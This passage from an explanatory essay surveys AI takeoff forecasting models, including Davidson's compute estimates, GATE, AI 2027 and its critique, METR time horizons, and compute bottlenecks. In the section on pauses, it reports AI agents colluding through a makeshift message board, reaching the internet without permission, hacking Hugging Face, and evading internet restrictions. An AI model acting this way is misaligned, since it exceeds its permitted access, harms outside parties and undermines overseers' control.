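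Hardware research, software research and spending on chips all increase effective compute, and the increase speeds up as AI automates some of this work. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross, and at an average of 20-fold it would take about three. Davidson's median result was three years. To model software more carefully, his later work with Houlden leaves out hardware research and rising spending. Trent Kannegieter wrote a review with five arguments for longer timelines, and Davidson encouraged its publication.

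The 10,000-fold gap is the most important input and the hardest to check. Nobody had built an AI at either end of it when Davidson made the estimate.

In March 2025, Epoch AI published GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Ege Erdil was the lead author, and his co-authors included Besiroglu and the economist Andrei Potlogea of the University of Edinburgh. GATE also assumes that more effective compute lets AI do more tasks, but it adds an economy in which investors look ahead. Each year, the economy divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. AI then takes over some of the tasks that produce output, which leaves more to invest. Rapid changes in investment carry extra costs, which limits how fast the economy can build data centers.

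With its default settings, GATE produces trillion-dollar investments in AI, growth of about 30 percent a year, and full automation within decades. Epoch AI said that users who changed the settings would find such results surprisingly hard to avoid. That is evidence about the model's structure, since every setting keeps the assumption that enough computing power eventually automates every task. Epoch AI put GATE online as a tool for exploring scenarios, so that others could test their own assumptions.

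### The models behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, wrote it with Scott Alexander's help. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a graduate student in philosophy before he worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, who did much of the modeling, studied computer science and economics and has a strong record in forecasting competitions.

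The project's timelines model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version extended the trend in AI's time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Another version started from a benchmark that AI was expected to master soon and added estimates of the time needed to close the remaining gaps between that and a superhuman coder.

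A second model covered the period after the superhuman coder. For each later stage, the team estimated how long human researchers alone would need to reach it, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research. A step that would take people ten years takes about five months if AI makes research 25 times as fast. In the model, superintelligence arrived within about a year of the superhuman coder. The team had no data on most of these times and speed-ups, so it relied on judgment.

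### Titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who posts as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the timelines model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It focused on the model's time-horizon curve. Some simulations assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the one before.

That assumption is the software feedback equation with an s of about 0.15, and infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether AI can now do tasks of one second or one hour, because the starting horizon does not appear in the sum. A forecast that ignores how capable AI is today needs a strong reason for its curve, and titotal did not think the project had one. *The practical value of flawed models* also describes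 distrusting this curve and setting its probability to nearly zero when experimenting with the program.

Lifland released a new version of the model on 8 June, after titotal had written most of the critique. titotal said that the new version answered some of the objections but that most still stood. Lifland replied that the model was flawed but still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see and criticize the reasoning. titotal had found the team helpful and open to criticism. The story was not the median forecast of any of its authors, who argued only that 2027 was a plausible year.

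They still disagreed about what to do with a model that has no good test. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a match with existing data before anyone relied on it, and objected most to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". Some readers asked which better model they should use. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but found its demand for a close match with past data excessive in places. The demand seems reasonable for this curve, because a simple exponential fitted the existing measurements about as well and gave later dates.

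It is hard to call either side trespassers. titotal claimed some familiarity with AI but no expertise, and tried to discuss only the mathematics and the program, which is about 300 lines long. Davidson trained in physics but has spent years on this question, including a period at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Faster, Please! Economists know how past technologies affected growth, and machine-learning researchers know how companies build AI. Ballantyne counts people as experts only if they have evidence as well as skill, and nobody has evidence from a completed takeoff.

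### The forecasts so far

METR's measurements are the best check on the speed of progress. In its January 2026 figures, the 50 percent time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. That spring, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its test tasks were too short to measure horizons that long reliably.

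When METR first published the trend in March 2025, it found a doubling time of about seven months. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of 3.3 hours for February 2026, less than a third of what METR measured, so progress had sped up. But horizons doubled about every three months from February to August 2025 and slightly more slowly over the next six months, so the doubling time showed no sign of shrinking within that year. With so few models and wide margins of error, the figures fit a faster exponential at least as well as a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

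The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*, reporting early in 2026 that the quantitative measures in the story had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace during 2025. A later grading put the figure at about 75 percent. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace it would arrive in about March 2028, and at 75 percent in about November 2027. The project chose its own measures and graded itself, but it published the comparison, and few of the outsiders who forecast the end of COVID-19 published one.

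The project's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025 it replaced its models with one that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. A change of a few months in an estimated doubling time can move such a forecast by more than a year.

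Forecasts of slower progress in AI's abilities have often done worse. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on other subjects) estimated on average a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Subject experts estimated 8.6 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

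Forecasts of slower economic growth have been more accurate. World output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year since the recovery from the pandemic, close to what most economists expected and less than half the rate that Roodman's model gave for 2020. Davidson's argument concerns AI that can replace people in most work, including research, so this slow growth doesn't refute it. But it means a quick rise in METR's time horizons is not yet evidence of a quick rise in world output.

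## Mechanisms the AI takeoff models may leave out

Demographers had been describing the mechanism missing from von Foerster's formula for three decades before he published the formula. No AI takeoff has been observed, so nobody can be as sure what the takeoff models leave out. Critics have proposed several candidates, and some models already include a few of them.

### Research labor and computing power

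AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive computers. If AI supplied unlimited research labor but the number of computers stayed the same, a shortage of experiments might hold progress back. Economists describe such bottlenecks with this production function:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and L is research labor, each measured so that today's value is 1. The two coefficients of ½ give the inputs equal weight. The substitution parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a fixed supply of either input eventually limits progress.

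If ρ is −1 and computing power stays at 1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(L + 1). Ten times as much labor makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labor only doubles it. For any negative ρ, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). The table gives the pace of progress relative to today's for different amounts of labor.

| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
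| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labor, but by a factor of 500 with a million times the labor. Early data on automation may therefore be little help in predicting where the process ends.

Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of substitution from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4, to argue that a takeoff based on software alone would soon fizzle out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution in AI companies themselves, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing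 power per researcher, computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), was 2.58. Any value above 1 means that computing power does not impose a ceiling. But experiments may have to grow as AI systems do. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments as large as the biggest training runs, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

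Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

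In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson had already answered the argument about large experiments. Training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen over ten years, yet software progress had not slowed. This counts against an elasticity of zero. A milder shortage could have gone unnoticed because companies were also hiring many more researchers.

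Davidson also objected to borrowing estimates of ρ from manufacturing. Those estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while a takeoff would multiply research labor by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. He thought ρ most likely lay between −0.2 and 0, and he gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that software would improve at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

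By September 2026 Davidson had co-written a more cautious assessment with 21 others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed. It concludes from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow.

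A bottleneck can also change the sign of the exponent s in the software feedback equation. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, s is 0.2 and progress accelerates. But if ρ is 0 and computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, a small increase in labor raises effort by only a third as much in percentage terms. Then s becomes 0.6/3 − 0.4, or −0.2, and progress slows down. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a similar threefold cut in the returns to research, which puts them below the level needed for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu show that if ρ is negative, acceleration can last only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

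Eth and Davidson assumed a ρ of 0 in their report. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes tasks that only people can do, but its author states that it does not cover bottlenecks in experiments or training.

### The time each generation takes

Training time limits how fast AI can improve, much as pregnancy limits how fast a population can double. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more.

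Suppose each new generation takes three months, however capable the AI is. The first generation doubles software efficiency, the next quadruples it, and the next two multiply it by 8 and 16. After a year, software is 1,024 times as efficient. This growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite at every date, whereas in the feedback equation with a positive s it reaches infinity in finite time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studies growth of this kind in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and finds that reaching infinity in finite time is harder than recent models based on economics imply.

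The objection rules out infinite improvement, but most people would still call a thousandfold improvement in a year an explosion. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, which takes less time than another such run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far such shortcuts can go.

### Weak links in the economy

The same mathematics applies to the whole economy. Suppose ρ is −1 across all the tasks people do, and software makes up 2 percent of them by value. If nobody changed jobs, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2 percent. Unlimited output in half of all tasks would double total output, and in 90 percent of tasks would multiply it by ten, so most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated.

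Economists call the remaining tasks weak links, an idea that comes partly from another 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI and found that bottlenecks could restrain growth, but that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Tonetti fitted such a model to American data since 1950 in a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated each year, a step they call a "heroic measurement".

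Bayesian Investor's blog reply to Jones and Tonetti, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of their framework but predicts earlier automation. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario. The disagreement is mostly about how soon AI will take over the last few tasks, and data on past automation can't settle that.

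Weak links do not necessarily make AI safer. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that breaking one link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before it makes the economy grow quickly.

### From code to products

Programming offers the best evidence so far on weak links, because AI already does much of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers who used autocomplete tools made 40 percent more code changes than comparable developers. The cumulative gain rose to 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with autonomous ones.

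Much of the gain disappeared before the software reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the extra code led to only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. App stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, or a ρ of −3. If the two had equal weight, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 percent.

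Other studies find that heavy use of AI has smaller effects than one might expect. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), based on more than 30 million code changes, estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised online code contributions by 3.6 percent. That study covers an earlier period, so it probably misses much of the effect of autonomous agents. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

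Proponents can reply that a takeoff would start inside AI companies, which don't have to wait for other firms to adopt AI. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by separating narrow capabilities, which help AI researchers, from broad ones, which help the rest of the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while the economy hardly changes.

AI companies may still have weak links. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code measure output at an early stage of the work, where Demirer and colleagues also found the largest gains.

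### Chips, memory, electricity and money

The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. If chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, AI's electricity use grows about 2.4-fold a year, or 31-fold in four years. If it started at 1 percent of a country's supply, it would reach 31 percent of that supply. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

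Memory could also run short, because three companies make nearly all of the specialized memory that the most advanced AI chips need. Most takeoff models treat hardware as a single quantity of computing power, so they can represent a shortage of memory or electricity only as slower growth in that quantity.

GATE and Davidson's 2023 model both include part of this mechanism. Models of software takeoff deliberately leave out hardware growth, since they are built to test whether progress could accelerate without it. Chan and colleagues focus on software for the same reason, and note that a better AI can be put to work on research almost immediately, while better chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

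Money is the other limit. If investment in AI were 1 percent of world output and tripled every year, it would reach 81 percent after four years. Investment can keep growing only if AI raises output or investors expect it to. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computers, but they leave it out of their numerical estimate because they expect it to be slower.

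### Pauses and political reactions

Investors' expectations affect AI progress. AI companies pay for their research largely with outside investment rather than revenue, so a convincing forecast of takeoff can help finance the research that leads to it. Similarly, the options formula changed prices in Chicago because traders acted on it.

People can also react by slowing down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*,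 then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Governments reacted less decisively. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, and six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump promised never to stifle AI. Local opposition has affected construction more directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

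A short pause changes a forecast very little. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves a company's time horizon only about 8 percent shorter than it would have been. Reactions such as pauses would matter much more if they grew with the danger, as people's caution grows with deaths in the epidemic model of Weitz and colleagues.

Their equation can be adapted to AI. Let v be the pace of progress if nobody reacted, p the actual pace, and c the pace at which incidents and public alarm cut progress in half. Then

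p = v/(1 + p/c)

If v is 2c, the actual pace is c. If AI becomes able to go ten times as fast, v is 20c and the actual pace is 4c, only four times what it was. These numbers are an illustration, and nobody has estimated c for AI. Competition could make the reaction much weaker, because a company that slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

The main takeoff models have no equation for how people might react to AI progress by slowing it down. GATE has investors who look ahead, but no regulators or alarmed developers. *AI 2027* has an alternative ending in which the leading company slows down, but that slowdown was written into the story rather than calculated. Cunningham and colleagues discuss political barriers in words but leave them out of their equations. The omission is reasonable in a model of what is technically possible, but anyone who uses such a model to predict a date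 is also assuming that nobody will react.

### What time horizons measure

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats the growth of AI's time horizons as evidence that AI is starting to automate AI research. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter Import AI, he writes that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, and argues that much of a researcher's work is tasks that take a few hours.

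Research also includes choosing which tasks are worth doing, and researchers can't always check their results quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on a well-defined optimization problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. AI companies can train models on tasks such as mathematics and coding by checking their answers automatically. Progress on such tasks may not carry over to work where feedback is slow or unclear.

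Rapid progress on part of the work may speed up overall progress only temporarily. Suppose an AI system's computing cost comes equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary speedup a growth spurt.

Self-reports are an even weaker measure. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is still a reason to doubt people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work.

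### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available measurements to test whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so tripling the effort eventually triples the efficiency. Tripling software efficiency raises AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks, by about seven points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points must roughly triple research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15 percent.

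Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies from early 2025 found no clear productivity gain, but in 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

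The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they list has software efficiency growing tenfold a year, counting improvements throughout the development process. Using that instead of a threefold increase lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent figure would exceed but the more modest gains from METR's survey would not. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself, and it doesn't reliably measure how far the loop was from doing so.

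Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's models were improving little on real research tasks, even though their benchmark scores were rising.

Other measures suggest the loop is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August 2026. In a separate comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. All these figures come from companies with an interest in the result, and the last one measures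 how much computing the agents used rather than what they achieved.

AI self-improvement can become self-sustaining before anyone notices. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI progress, like the one used for epidemics. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that are larger in total. Progress can also be fast when the number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying more computers, so speed alone is not enough to determine whether AI has crossed the threshold. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold but are "likely approaching" it.

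Skeptics of rapid AI progress have also made large mistakes, as the forecasts for the mathematics Olympiad showed. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent.
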